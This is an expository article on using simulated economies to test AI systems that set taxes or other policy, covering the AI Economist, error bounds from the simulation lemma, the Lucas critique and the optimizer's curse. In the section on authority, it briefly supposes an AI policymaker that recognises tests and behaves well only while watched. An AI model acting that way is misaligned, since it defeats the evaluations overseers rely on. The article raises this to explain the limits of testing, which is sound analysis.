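# Simulated economies as tests of AI policymakers

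## What a simulated economy is and how an AI policymaker is tested in one

A simulated economy is a computer program that tracks a population, and often firms, banks and a government, and computes what happens as people work, trade, save and pay taxes. Economists have built such programs since the mid-20th century, mostly to forecast and to compare policies. Since about 2020, some AI researchers have used them to test AI systems that act as the government. The AI system sets taxes, subsidies, interest rates or lockdown rules, and the program calculates a score for how well the population fared.

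An AI system in this role is called an AI policymaker, although papers also call it the planner, the principal or the government agent. The program that computes the consequences is the simulator. The word "policy" can be confusing because in machine learning it means any rule by which a system picks its next action, so a simulated carpenter has a policy just as the tax office does. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two senses in a footnote. Using "policy" only for what a government does and "strategy" for what a simulated person learns to do avoids the confusion.

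### One test from start to finish

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a world small enough to describe almost completely. Four people (ten in some versions) live on a grid. They gather wood and stone, sell them to one another for coins, and build houses. A house uses up one unit of each material and pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on a building skill that varies between people and stays fixed. Everything costs effort: a step across the grid costs 0.21 units, a house 2.1. Each person tries to raise his or her own utility,

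$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L$$

where $C$ is the number of coins the person holds, $L$ is the effort spent so far, and $\eta$ (0.23 in these runs) makes each further coin worth a little less than the one before.

The AI policymaker moves first. It sees market prices, what people own and what they earned last year, but not how skilled they are. It picks a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. Rates run from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five, which allows about 1.8 billion different schedules. Suppose it picks 20 per cent for the first 9 coins of income, 10 per cent between 9 and 39, and 40 per cent between 39 and 84. Someone who earns 50 coins then owes 1.8 + 3.0 + 4.4 = 9.2 coins.

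People then respond to the tax rates, which they can see. A year lasts 100 time steps, and at each step every person moves, trades, builds or rests. If tax takes too much of the price of a house, a skilled builder may build fewer houses. At the end of the year, the simulator adds up each person's income, collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among everyone. One run lasts ten years.

The simulator also computes the welfare score, which is the number the researchers have told the AI policymaker to raise. Zheng and colleagues used two, in separate experiments. One is a weighted average of everyone's utility, in which people with lower incomes count for more. The other multiplies equality by output. Output is the sum of all incomes, and equality among $N$ people is

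$$\mathrm{eq} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\mathrm{gini}$$

where the Gini index is the usual measure of how unevenly people hold money. Equality is 0 when one person has everything and 1 when all have the same.

Multiplying equality by output determines how much of one is worth giving up for more of the other. If two people have 10 and 30 coins, equality is 0.5, output is 40, and the score is 20. If a tax makes the richer person work less and leaves the two with 13 and 17 coins, output falls by a quarter but the score rises to 26. A voter who cares mainly about output would call that a bad tax, but the researchers had already decided the tradeoff when they chose the score.

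After that the AI policymaker tries again. Zheng and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which choices followed by higher scores become more likely. The simulated people learn in the same way, each from their own utility. After about a billion time steps under taxation, the researchers compared the AI policymaker's score with the scores of other tax schedules in the same world: no tax at all, a stylised version of US federal income tax, and the Saez tax, which comes from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. An AI policymaker's simulation record is the set of scores it collects in this way, in one simulator or several.

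### Two levels, one formula

This procedure nests one learning problem inside another. *The AI Economist* (2020), the first version of the tax study, describes them as inner and outer. On the outside, the AI policymaker looks for the policy with the best welfare score. On the inside, people look for the strategies that serve them best under whatever policy is in force. Their self-interest limits what the AI policymaker can achieve, since no tax can rely on people doing what they would not choose to do. Gasztowtt and colleagues put the whole problem in one line:

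$$\phi^* \in \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\phi \in \Phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mathcal{E}(\mathcal{M}^{\phi})}\left[u_0(\phi,\pi)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is a policy, for instance seven tax rates, and $\Phi$ is the set of policies the AI policymaker may choose from. $\mathcal{M}^{\phi}$ is the simulated economy with that policy in force. $\mathcal{E}$ is a procedure that takes this economy and returns $\pi$, the strategies people settle on. Because people may settle in more than one way, $\mathbb{E}$ takes an average. The welfare score is $u_0$. The policymaker's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected welfare score once people have adapted to it. Game theorists call this arrangement, in which a leader commits first and followers respond, a Stackelberg game.

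The AI policymaker can use any search method with this formula. Gasztowtt and colleagues use a language model without further training. They prompt it with a description of the setting and a list of the policies tried so far with their scores, and ask for the next policy. They then let people adapt to that policy, add its score to the list and ask again.

The inner loop, in which people adapt to a policy, is harder to get right. If people and the AI policymaker learn at similar speeds, the policy at any moment suits how people behaved a while ago, as Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field. The journal version of the tax study, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), also titled *The AI Economist*, shows the welfare score swinging widely early in training for this reason. They therefore staggered the learning. People first learned to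 earn a living without taxes, then faced almost random tax rates, and the AI policymaker began to optimise only after that. Gasztowtt and colleagues instead reset people to a pretrained state for each new policy in two of their three environments, and gave them a fixed number of rounds to adjust. They chose the smallest number at which expected behaviours appeared, such as overharvesting a common resource when nothing restrained it.

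Such choices affect what a score means. If the researchers stop the inner learning too soon, they test the policy against simulated people who have not yet worked out how to get round it, and the score may well be too high.

### Four kinds of simulator

The large macroeconometric models that spread from the 1950s used equations for totals such as consumption and investment, eventually hundreds or thousands of them, with coefficients estimated from past statistics. In 1976 Robert Lucas objected that people change their plans when policy changes, so the old coefficients may stop holding (the Lucas critique). Many economists then turned to models that derive behaviour from what households and firms are trying to achieve. Builders of agent-based models instead wrote rules by hand for many separate people or firms and let the totals emerge from their interaction. The simulators in AI policy tests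 mostly keep the separate people but don't use hand-written rules for their behaviour. In the formula, they differ mainly in how they implement $\mathcal{E}$.

In an invented toy economy, the reactions come from optimisation. The author makes up a world, decides what its inhabitants want, and uses reinforcement learning to find out what they would do. Data play hardly any part. Zheng and colleagues used no outside dataset, although they did set skills and the burden of effort so that the income distribution had roughly the same shape as that of the United States in 2018. That shape is the only resemblance. The inhabitants' responses to a tax follow from the invented geography, the invented burden of effort, and the assumption that everyone pursues their own utility competently, not from American evidence.

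In a model fitted to data, the modeler chooses the equations and estimates their constants statistically. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) applies this approach to the Covid-19 pandemic. It combines a standard model of contagion with a model in which lockdowns raise unemployment and unemployment lowers output, and an AI policymaker balances limiting deaths against preserving jobs. The modeler can estimate how strongly unemployment moved with lockdowns in the months on record, but must assume that the relation has the chosen form and that it will hold under rules no government has tried.

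Researchers have also used language models to simulate the people in an economy. For each person, they give a model a written profile, a memory of earlier events and a description of current conditions, then ask it how much to work or spend. Such a simulator draws on data indirectly, through the very large body of human writing on which a company trained the model. Its designer assumes that a model told to be a 45-year-old plumber will respond to a tax rebate as plumbers do. The designer usually still has to supply the profiles and the rules for wages, prices and taxes, as in older simulators.

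A learned simulator uses machine learning to estimate behaviour or dynamics from records. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated 2014 to 2018 interviews with American households to train neural networks that predict how a household changes its spending and working hours when its circumstances change. The simulated households do what similar households did rather than optimising, so the model does not need to assume that people are rational. It assumes instead that people facing a new tax will react as people reacted to the changes of those years.

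The rest of that simulator is much more traditional. Firms, a bank and the government's budget follow textbook equations, and the researchers tuned the constants until simulated totals tracked the real ones from 2015 to 2019. Mi and colleagues say they did not learn everything from data because few datasets record how households, firms and markets respond to the same event. A simulator can therefore be partly learned, and half of this one is a traditional model fitted to data.

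The value of any of the four as a test depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely the simulator's responses match those of the real economy for the question being asked, rather than on how much data it contains. A simulator may reproduce last year's consumption exactly and still be wrong about the effect of doubling a tax rate. Results from any of these programs are, in the words of Tacchetti and colleagues, "always bounded by the plausibility of the model", and by how reliably it fits the data.

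### What a good record might show

A government appointing a finance minister or a central banker can look at the candidate's record in earlier posts. That record is imperfect evidence, because nobody can observe how the economy would have fared under a different policy, but it comes from a real economy. An AI policymaker has almost no such record and cannot easily acquire one. As Zheng and colleagues point out, opportunities for rigorous experiments with real policy are limited, and such experiments raise ethical questions.

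An AI system's record in simulation is the obvious substitute for a minister's past record. It is better in one respect, because a researcher can run the same economy twice, with the same people and the same random events, change only the policy, and compare the results. But the simulator only partly matches the real economy. How far can a good record in simulation support giving an AI system real authority over policy?

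One possible way round the problem is a regulatory sandbox, which people sometimes confuse with a simulation, partly because programmers call a sealed-off software environment a "sandbox". A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in the real world. An authority lets someone try a new product or method on a limited number of people for a limited time, and keeps the power to stop it. For example, a town might let an AI system set parking charges for six months. The trial would show how real drivers react, but it could also harm them. It would not show effects that appear only when a whole country changes its rules, such as changes in wages or housing prices. A simulation can include those effects without harming anyone, but the reactions in it are all produced by a model.

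People who cite a simulation record could have any of three claims in mind, and the evidence each one needs is different.

The most modest claim is that the system can optimise a score it has been given, and simulator results are direct evidence for it. Mi and colleagues let a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek try out tax policies in their simulator before choosing one. When told to raise GDP, it generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.89 per cent higher than when the same model decided without the simulator. When told to raise welfare, it chose higher and more progressive taxes, and welfare in the final year was 34.40 per cent higher and GDP 11.11 per cent lower. These results show skill at pursuing the goals the researchers set, but they don't help a country decide which goal to set. The gains were also calculated by the simulator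 itself.

A bolder claim is that the policy would work in a real country. That depends on how closely the simulator matches a real economy, and the researchers mostly decline to make the claim. Zheng and colleagues write that their conclusions are not meant for the real world. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* calls itself a proof of concept and does not endorse its AI policies for actual policymaking. These disclaimers leave open how realistic a simulator would have to be before anyone could drop them. Zheng and colleagues expect that defining "sufficient realism" will take people from many disciplines.

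The claim that the system can be trusted with authority is stronger still, and it does not follow from the claim about the policy. A parliament can read, debate, pass and repeal a fixed tax schedule without giving any power to the AI system that found it. A system with authority would keep making choices in circumstances that nobody simulated, while interested parties try to mislead it and perhaps after someone has changed its goal. A system that can tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, might also behave well only while it is being watched. A simulator could have perfect fidelity on income tax and still test none of this unless its author had included it.

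## How errors in a simulator limit what a test can show

Every simulator gets something wrong about the real economy, so anyone relying on a simulated welfare score needs to know how far the errors could have moved it. If the size of the errors were known, a theorem would put a limit on that effect. In practice, the effect also depends on how people react to a policy nobody has tried, and on how many policies the AI policymaker tested before it found one with a high score.

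### Errors that build up over time

A simulator that is almost right about any single year can be badly wrong over thirty years, because each simulated year starts where the previous one ended and inherits its errors. The simulation lemma is the standard result on how large the error can grow. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved it for reinforcement learning in an unfamiliar environment.

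In the lemma's setting, the economy is always in one of a list of states, such as "boom with low debt". Each year the government takes the action its policy prescribes for the current state. The economy then yields a reward, that year's contribution to the welfare score, which lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. It also moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The value $V$ of a policy is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward $t$ years away multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. If $\gamma=0.95$, a reward 14 years away counts about half as much as one today. A policy that earned the highest reward every year would have the value $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so with $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, values range from 0 to 20.

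Suppose the simulator's rewards are never off by more than $e_R$. Suppose also that its probabilities for next year's state are never off by more than $e_P$, where $e_P$ adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states. Then for any policy, the real value $V$ and the simulated value $\hat V$ satisfy

$$|V-\hat V| \;\le\; \frac{e_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, e_P\, R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

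Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give this form for $R_{\max}=1$. The proof is short. A policy's value is this year's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the economy goes next, so $V = R + \gamma P V$, where $P$ is the table of transition probabilities under that policy. The same equation holds in the simulator, with hats on every symbol except $\gamma$. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

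$$V-\hat V = (R-\hat R) + \gamma(P-\hat P)V + \gamma\hat P(V-\hat V)$$

Let $D$ be the largest absolute difference in value. The reward term is at most $e_R$. Each row of probabilities adds up to 1 in both tables, so the differences in a row add up to 0, and subtracting a constant from every entry of $V$ doesn't change the term with $P-\hat P$. If the constant is the midpoint of the scale, no entry is then further than $R_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$ from zero, and the term is at most $\gamma e_P R_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$. The remaining term is at most $\gamma D$, because an average of differences can't exceed the largest of them. So $D \le e_R + \gamma e_P R_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma)) + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

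Take $\gamma = 0.95$, $R_{\max}=1$, perfect rewards ($e_R=0$) and $e_P = 0.02$. This means that in any state the simulator puts at most one percentage point of probability on the wrong outcome, an accuracy most economists would be delighted with. The bound is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02 \times 1}{2 \times 0.05^2} = 3.8$$

on a scale of 20. When a government compares two policies, one simulated value could be 3.8 too high and the other 3.8 too low, so the true gap may differ from the simulated gap by up to 7.6. On this bound alone, a simulated lead of 5 does not settle which policy is better.

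Lobel and Parr show that the classic bound is too pessimistic. Its proof charges the simulator with a fresh error every year on the full probability, even though some of that probability had already gone astray in earlier years. By tracking how much of the simulated and real distributions still overlaps, they get

$$|V-\hat V| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e_R}{1-\gamma(1-e_P/2)}$$

for $R_{\max}=1$. In the example this is 3.19 rather than 3.8, and 6.39 rather than 7.6 for a gap between two policies. The improvement matters more for patient governments. At $\gamma=0.99$ the scale runs to 100, and the classic bound for the same $e_P$ is 99, which is useless. The tighter one is about 50, which is merely terrible.

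The tighter bound cannot be improved in general, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it. In an economic version of that case, a boom yields a reward of 1 a year and a slump yields 0. In reality both last forever, but in the simulator the boom has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning into the slump. Starting from the boom, the real value is 20 and the simulated value is 16.81.

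Their case extends to a choice between policies. Suppose policy B carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of a permanent slump and policy A carries none, but the simulator swaps these risks. B then scores 20 and A scores 16.81 in the simulator, while in reality A scores 20 and B scores 16.81. A government that follows the simulator adopts the worse policy and loses 3.19, about a sixth of what it could have had, because of an error of one percentage point in each risk.

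Such a result needs every error to push in the same direction, year after year, in states where the economy actually spends its time. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, gives an exact identity that makes this visible. For a fixed policy and correct rewards, it amounts to

$$V-\hat V = \gamma\,(I-\gamma\hat P)^{-1}(P-\hat P)V$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor $(P-\hat P)V$ is the error in one year's outlook, with its sign. The inverse matrix adds up these errors over the states that the simulated economy passes through, with later ones discounted. A simulator that makes recessions too frequent but too short may therefore come out about right. An error in a state the policy never leads to adds nothing.

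Comparisons between policies can be more accurate still, because errors that two policies share largely cancel. Suppose both policies carry the 1 per cent risk of a permanent slump and the simulator leaves it out for both, while policy A earns 1.0 a year in the boom and policy B earns 0.9. The simulated values are 20 and 18, and the real ones are 16.81 and 15.13. Each simulated value is about 3 too high, but the gap between them is only 0.32 too large (2 instead of 1.68), and the simulator correctly ranks A above B. This is why a simulator with a poor forecasting record may still rank two similar tax schedules correctly. The same reasoning does not apply when comparing a radical policy with the existing one, because the two lead the economy into different states, where the simulator's errors may be unrelated.

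The lemma is hard to apply to a real economy because nobody can measure $e_P$, the largest error over all states and actions, including ones that have never occurred. Kearns and Singh calculated how many visits to a state are enough to guarantee that a learning system's estimates there are good enough. The number grows with the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the tolerable error takes 16 times as many visits. Unlike a robot that can go down the same corridor thousands of times, a country can't repeat the spring of 2020. The lemma also assumes that the simulator and the real economy have the same states. If the simulator leaves out emigration, for example, $e_P$ is undefined.

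### Reactions to policies nobody has tried

In an economy, much of $P$ consists of people deciding what to do, and they decide partly on the basis of the policy. The Lucas critique starts from this fact. The models that Lucas criticised in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* had the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

with $y$ for the condition of the economy, $x$ for what the government does, $\varepsilon$ for random shocks and $\theta$ for numbers that describe behaviour, such as how much of an extra dollar people spend. Economists held $\theta$ fixed at its estimated value, fed in a new series of government actions and read off the result. Lucas replied that $\theta$ depends on the rule the government follows. If $\lambda$ stands for that rule, the economist needs the whole function $\theta(\lambda)$, and data from a period with one rule reveal it at one point.

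Lucas's example of a tax credit for investment shows how large the resulting error can be. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits assuming that firms expect any tax change to last. Lucas worked out what happens if they don't, using a cost of capital of 14 per cent and wear of 15 per cent a year. At those rates, holding a 100-dollar machine for a year costs a firm 29 dollars in finance and wear. A permanent credit of 10 per cent makes machines cheaper now and later, so the yearly cost falls by a tenth, or 2.90 dollars. If firms expect the credit to lapse next year, they pay 90 dollars for a machine now and expect machines to sell at full price again then, so the cost of holding it for that year falls by 11.40 dollars.

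Lucas then considered a credit that is off for five years on average and on for one. In the off years firms invest slightly less, because a credit next year would reduce the resale value of whatever they buy now. This adds 1.70 dollars to the yearly cost. Switching the credit on therefore cuts the cost by 13.10 dollars, about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would, and in his model firms' desired stock of machines rises in proportion. Lucas calculated this ratio rather than observing it, and he expected it to be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays in investment. The tax rate, the firms and their technology are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the firms' beliefs about next year, which the older method did not account for.

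Lucas thought the models forecast well, but argued that this did not make them reliable for comparing policies. Forecasters kept adjusting the constants in their equations as errors appeared, which can keep forecasts accurate for the next few quarters while behaviour drifts slowly. These adjustments cannot show how behaviour would change under a new tax rule. He wrote that simulations with these models could "provide no useful information as to the actual consequences of alternative economic policies".

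The critique applies fully to fitted models and learned simulators, since both carry over behaviour from past policies. It applies less to simulators in which people work out new strategies under every policy, and Zheng and colleagues claim that theirs avoids it for this reason. But working out new strategies only helps if the simulated people want what real people want and have the same ways of avoiding a tax.

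Lucas also made a constructive proposal, which poses a difficulty for anyone who wants to put an AI system in charge. He thought economists could predict how people would respond to a stable rule that they understood, because the public and the economist would then expect the same actions from the government. He saw little hope of predicting responses to a series of ad hoc decisions. He granted that an official with discretion might outperform any rule, but argued that nobody could show this in advance by quantitative evaluation.

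An AI policymaker falls somewhere between the two. A neural network that no one retrains is mathematically a fixed rule, since the same inputs give the same tax rates. But even economists can't read that rule, and people would have to learn it by living under it. If its operators retrain it every year, it isn't fixed either. A published schedule of seven tax rates, by contrast, meets Lucas's condition quite well, whether a person or an AI found it.

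### Small departures from past policy

Taken strictly, the Lucas critique would rule out predicting the effect of even a quarter-point rise in interest rates. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) offers a partial reply. It assumes that people cannot see which regime the government is following and infer it from the government's actions. A policy change then has a direct effect, which a model with fixed behaviour predicts, and a further effect if people conclude that the regime has changed. An intervention is modest if it gives people no good reason to draw that conclusion. To judge this, Leeper and Zha divide the predicted direct effect by the standard deviation of such effects under the current regime, and they distrust the prediction if the result is near 2 or above.

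They tried this in a small theoretical economy with two regimes. Money grows by about 3 per cent a year in one and about 13 per cent in the other. People begin 98 per cent sure that they are in the 3 per cent regime, and the central bank then adds extra money. The table gives the effects on output after four years, in standard deviations.

| Extra money growth | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
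|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of a standard deviation a month, for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| One third of a standard deviation a month, for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Eight standard deviations a month, for 4 months | 0.22 | −0.17 |

The model with fixed behaviour fails completely on the long push of two thirds of a standard deviation. It predicts a sizeable rise in output, but by the end people have almost stopped believing in the low-growth regime and output is roughly where it would have been without the push. The sharp four-month push adds the same total amount of extra money growth. People believe almost at once that a new regime has begun, but they change their minds again when the push stops. After four years little trace of it remains in output, though predictions for the first few months would still have been poor.

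Fifty small policy changes in the same direction are not modest in Leeper and Zha's sense, because people will notice the pattern and earlier data will stop being a guide to how they behave. This matters for the common suggestion to let AI policymakers make only small changes.

The test can give false alarms and miss real problems. When Leeper and Zha brought the two regimes closer together, at 6.4 and 9.4 per cent money growth, the same 48-month push had a direct effect of 3.32 standard deviations on output. That was large enough to count as a warning, yet the effect of changed beliefs was only −0.06. They also note that the test can miss a problem if people were unsure about the regime to begin with. The problem remains even when a model contains forward-looking people. Harrison (2014), an economist at the Bank of England, argues that simulations of announcements about future interest rates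 need the same check, because the usual models assume that people never doubt which regime they are in.

Using a model fitted to American data from 1959 to 1998, Leeper and Zha conclude that many interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and that some of these still shift the economy enough to matter. So past data can support some policy advice. It is less clear how far this applies to taxes. Interest rates move often enough to show what normal variation looks like, but many countries keep the same income tax schedule for years. An AI policymaker that searches 1.8 billion schedules for the best score may also choose one far from any that governments have used, unless someone restricts its search.

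### The winner of a large search

Searching for the best policy introduces a further error, even in a simulator that has no bias for or against any particular policy. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied what happens when someone estimates the value of several options, each with some error, and picks the one with the highest estimate. The winner usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be favourable. Its estimate is therefore too high on average, even if each individual estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

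In symbols, let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$, let $\hat\mu_i$ be an unbiased estimate of it, and let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_w] \;\ge\; \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_w]$$

The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. Since the estimate for the best option is right on average, the winning estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of whichever option wins.

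Suppose an AI policymaker tries 100 equally good tax policies, each with a true welfare score of 100. The simulated scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the best simulated score will be about 107.5. The researchers would report a 7.5 per cent improvement over the average policy that was due entirely to luck. With 10 policies the figure would be 4.6 per cent, and with 1,000 about 9.7 per cent. With 1.8 billion it would be between 18 and 19 per cent, if the errors were independent.

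The overestimate is smaller when some policies are better than others, as real ones are. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for a choice among three options. If the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values lie one standard deviation apart, the excess falls to 0.54 and the best option wins 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the excess is 0.07 and the best option wins 98 per cent of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, an error that a reader pointed out.

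Choosing the policy with the highest score may be sensible. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the error lies in the estimate of how much the choice will achieve. If the true values of the 100 policies have a standard deviation of 3 per cent, the same as the errors, the winner scores 10.6 per cent above average in the simulator, and its true value is about 5.3 per cent above. A government that adopts it does well, but gets only half the gain the researchers promised.

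Smith and Winkler propose to correct for this in advance by moving every estimate towards the value expected before seeing it. The correction is greater when the errors are large compared with the real differences. In the example, the right correction is one half. But its size depends on how large the simulator's errors are, which is what nobody could measure in the simulation lemma.

Gelman's post also covers a case closer to what an AI policymaker does, which is to choose an option in every situation that might come up rather than choose once among finished policies. Suppose the policymaker picks between two equally good options in each of ten years, again with independent errors of 3 per cent. Each year's pick looks about 1.7 per cent better than it is. Averaging over the ten years doesn't remove this excess, because it has the same sign every time, but does make the result look steadier.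 A careless reader could therefore mistake the excess for a small but reliable gain.

All of this assumes independent errors, but a simulator's errors are usually correlated across policies. Two tax schedules that differ by five points in one bracket will share most of the simulator's error. If every pair of policies has the same correlation $\rho$, the winner's excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. In the example of 100 equal policies, it falls from 7.5 per cent to 5.3 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 2.4 at 0.9. The shared part of the error does not change the ranking, but it makes all the scores too high or too low together, which matters when they are compared with figures from outside the simulator.

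Correlated errors do more harm when they depend on what the policies contain. If a simulator understates how easily rich people can move income abroad, all tax schedules with high top rates will score too well, and a search for the best policy will settle among them. Researchers should always score a winning policy on fresh runs with new random events, which corrects for luck in those events. But more runs don't correct for a mistaken assumption about tax avoidance, because every run contains it.

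*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that model errors can account for all of a reported gain. Several countries have used algorithms to assign refugees to the cities where they are predicted to be most likely to find work, and published estimates of the gain in employment range from 22 to 75 per cent. Bastani and colleagues built an artificial dataset that closely resembles the real one, except that no assignment can do better than chance. They then tested a published method that fits a model to the data, finds the best assignment according to that model, and also uses a model to estimate the benefit. The method reported gains of around 60 per cent, although the true gain was zero.

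Bastani and colleagues show that two common defences of such estimates are not enough: that the model predicts well on new data, and that researchers chose the policy with one half of the data and evaluated it with the other. Modern machine learning methods pull their estimates towards simple patterns to avoid fitting noise. The resulting bias can be large for the cases a new policy would create, even if it is tiny across the cases on record. Two models trained on separate halves of the data have the same bias, so the second repeats the mistakes of the first. Bastani and colleagues also examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model, optimised a decision with it and reported a gain. Of these, 53 estimated the gain from a model, and 35 of those did so with the same model they had used to optimise the decision.

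Their result does not show that the real refugee programmes failed. One team that published an estimate has since begun to evaluate its programme without a model, and Bastani and colleagues call the preliminary results promising. This method uses data on refugees whom the old system happened to place where the new one would have, and gives more weight to placements that were less likely. It works because thousands of refugees received separate and partly random placements. A country has only one income tax at a time, so the method is mostly unavailable for national policies.

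Simulator errors also make it harder to compare AI systems. When two systems are tested in the same simulator, the better optimiser may score higher partly because it finds good policies and partly because it finds policies whose results the simulator overstates. The score alone doesn't show how much of the lead comes from each.

### Whether anyone can verify a simulator

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that no model of a natural system can be checked once and for all and certified as correct. Government agencies at the time were describing computer models as verified or validated, including models of how groundwater might carry waste away from a nuclear repository.

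Oreskes and her colleagues used "verify" to mean showing that a model is true. They held that this is possible only in a closed system such as arithmetic, where the definitions contain everything that matters. A programmer can verify in this sense that a program solves its equations correctly. Groundwater is an open system, because geologists know the rock only where they have drilled, factors outside the model keep affecting the water, and the measurements rest on further assumptions.

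A correct prediction does not prove that a model is true. If a model correctly predicts a water level, a different model could have predicted the same level, or two mistakes in the model could have cancelled out. Oreskes and her colleagues therefore held that observations can confirm a model only to some degree. They thought models were most useful for exploring what-if questions and finding out which assumptions need more study.

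An economy is at least as open to outside influences as an aquifer, and the people in it also react to news. Two simulators could both reproduce a fall in consumption after a past tax rise, one because people have less money to spend and the other because they expect further rises. If the government then credibly announces that the next tax rise will be the last, only the first simulator predicts that consumption will fall again.

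This argument is too broad, since it applies equally to the models engineers use for bridges and to a finance minister's mental picture of the economy. If no model of an open system can be verified, then lack of verification is no reason to trust one model less than another, and a government still has to make decisions.

Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, offered a more usable standard. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), she pointed out that climate scientists already know their models are false in many details, so it makes little sense to ask whether evidence confirms a model as a whole. Evidence can support a narrower claim, such as that a model is adequate for projecting the change in global average temperature to within a stated margin. The same model may be useless for projecting rainfall in one valley. In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose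 View* (2020), she added that adequacy depends not only on how well a model matches the world but also on who uses it, by what method and in what circumstances.

Parker's standard requires a tax policy study to state what its simulator is adequate for, which most simulation studies don't do. The study might say, for example, "this simulator is adequate for telling which of these two schedules gives higher employment over the next three years, if the difference is more than half a percentage point". Credibility standards for simulations in medicine and engineering start from a statement of this kind. Economists can gather evidence on such a claim by looking for past reforms of similar size and checking whether the simulator would have ranked them correctly. An unfounded assumption about emigration may not matter for the claim if both schedules would drive away the same few people.

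Parker acknowledges that evidence of a model's adequacy can still be hard to find. A good match with the past supports adequacy for a future use only if there is some reason to think that the same features of the model matter in both. For a policy far outside past experience, that reason is often missing, and her standard then faces the problem Lucas raised for economists. It does at least make clear which uses the past data can support.

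How a simulator is used matters especially for AI policymakers. A simulator could be adequate for comparing two tax schedules written by finance ministry officials who had never seen it, since they could not have fitted the schedules to its flaws. The same simulator could be inadequate for training an AI system, which tries millions of policies and keeps those that score well, including any that do so only because of the simulator's flaws. Validating the simulator for the ministry's comparison therefore does not validate it for training the AI system, even if the country, the tax and the welfare score are the same.

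## Tax policies learned in invented economies

Zheng, Trott and their colleagues, most of them at the software company Salesforce, published the founding study of AI policymakers in several versions between 2020 and 2022. Their system, the AI Economist, sets taxes in Gather-Trade-Build, a grid world where simulated people gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. This world isn't modeled on a real economy, so researchers can use it to test whether an AI system can find good policies at all, without also having to ask whether the simulator is accurate.

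### A one-step economy with a known answer

Before turning to the trading world, Zheng and colleagues tried the AI Economist on a problem that economists had already solved. In this simpler economy, 100 people each make a single decision, which is how long to work. Someone with hourly wage $\nu$ who works $l$ hours earns $z = \nu l$, pays tax, receives an equal share of the revenue, and ends up with utility

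$$u = \tilde z - c\,l^{\delta}$$

where $\tilde z$ is income after tax and redistribution, $c = 0.0005$ and $\delta = 3.5$. Nobody trades, so one person's hours have no effect on what anyone else can earn.

A person in this economy works until one more hour costs as much effort as it brings in. At a marginal tax rate $\tau$ this means

$$l = \left(\frac{(1-\tau)\,\nu}{c\,\delta}\right)^{1/(\delta-1)}$$

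if we ignore the hundredth of their own tax that people get back. With a wage of 20 and no tax, the answer is 42 hours. With a 50 per cent tax it is 32. Economists summarise such reactions by the elasticity of income, the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep, $1-\tau$, rises by 1 per cent. Here it is $1/(\delta-1) = 0.4$ for everyone.

The Saez tax comes from weighing two effects of a small tax rise. Suppose the government raises the marginal rate by $d\tau$ on a narrow band of income of width $dz$ at $z$. Everyone above the band, a fraction $1-F(z)$ of the population, pays $d\tau\,dz$ more. Moving a coin from them to the population at large is worth $1-G(z)$, where $G(z)$ is the weight that the welfare score gives to people above $z$, relative to the average person. The cost comes from people inside the band, a fraction $f(z)\,dz$. Each of them earns less by $e\,z\,d\tau/(1-\tau)$,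 where $e$ is the elasticity, and the government loses the share $\tau$ of that. At the best rate the gain and the loss are equal:

$$(1-F)(1-G) = \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,e\,z\,f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+\alpha(z)\,e}, \qquad \alpha(z)=\frac{z f(z)}{1-F(z)}$$

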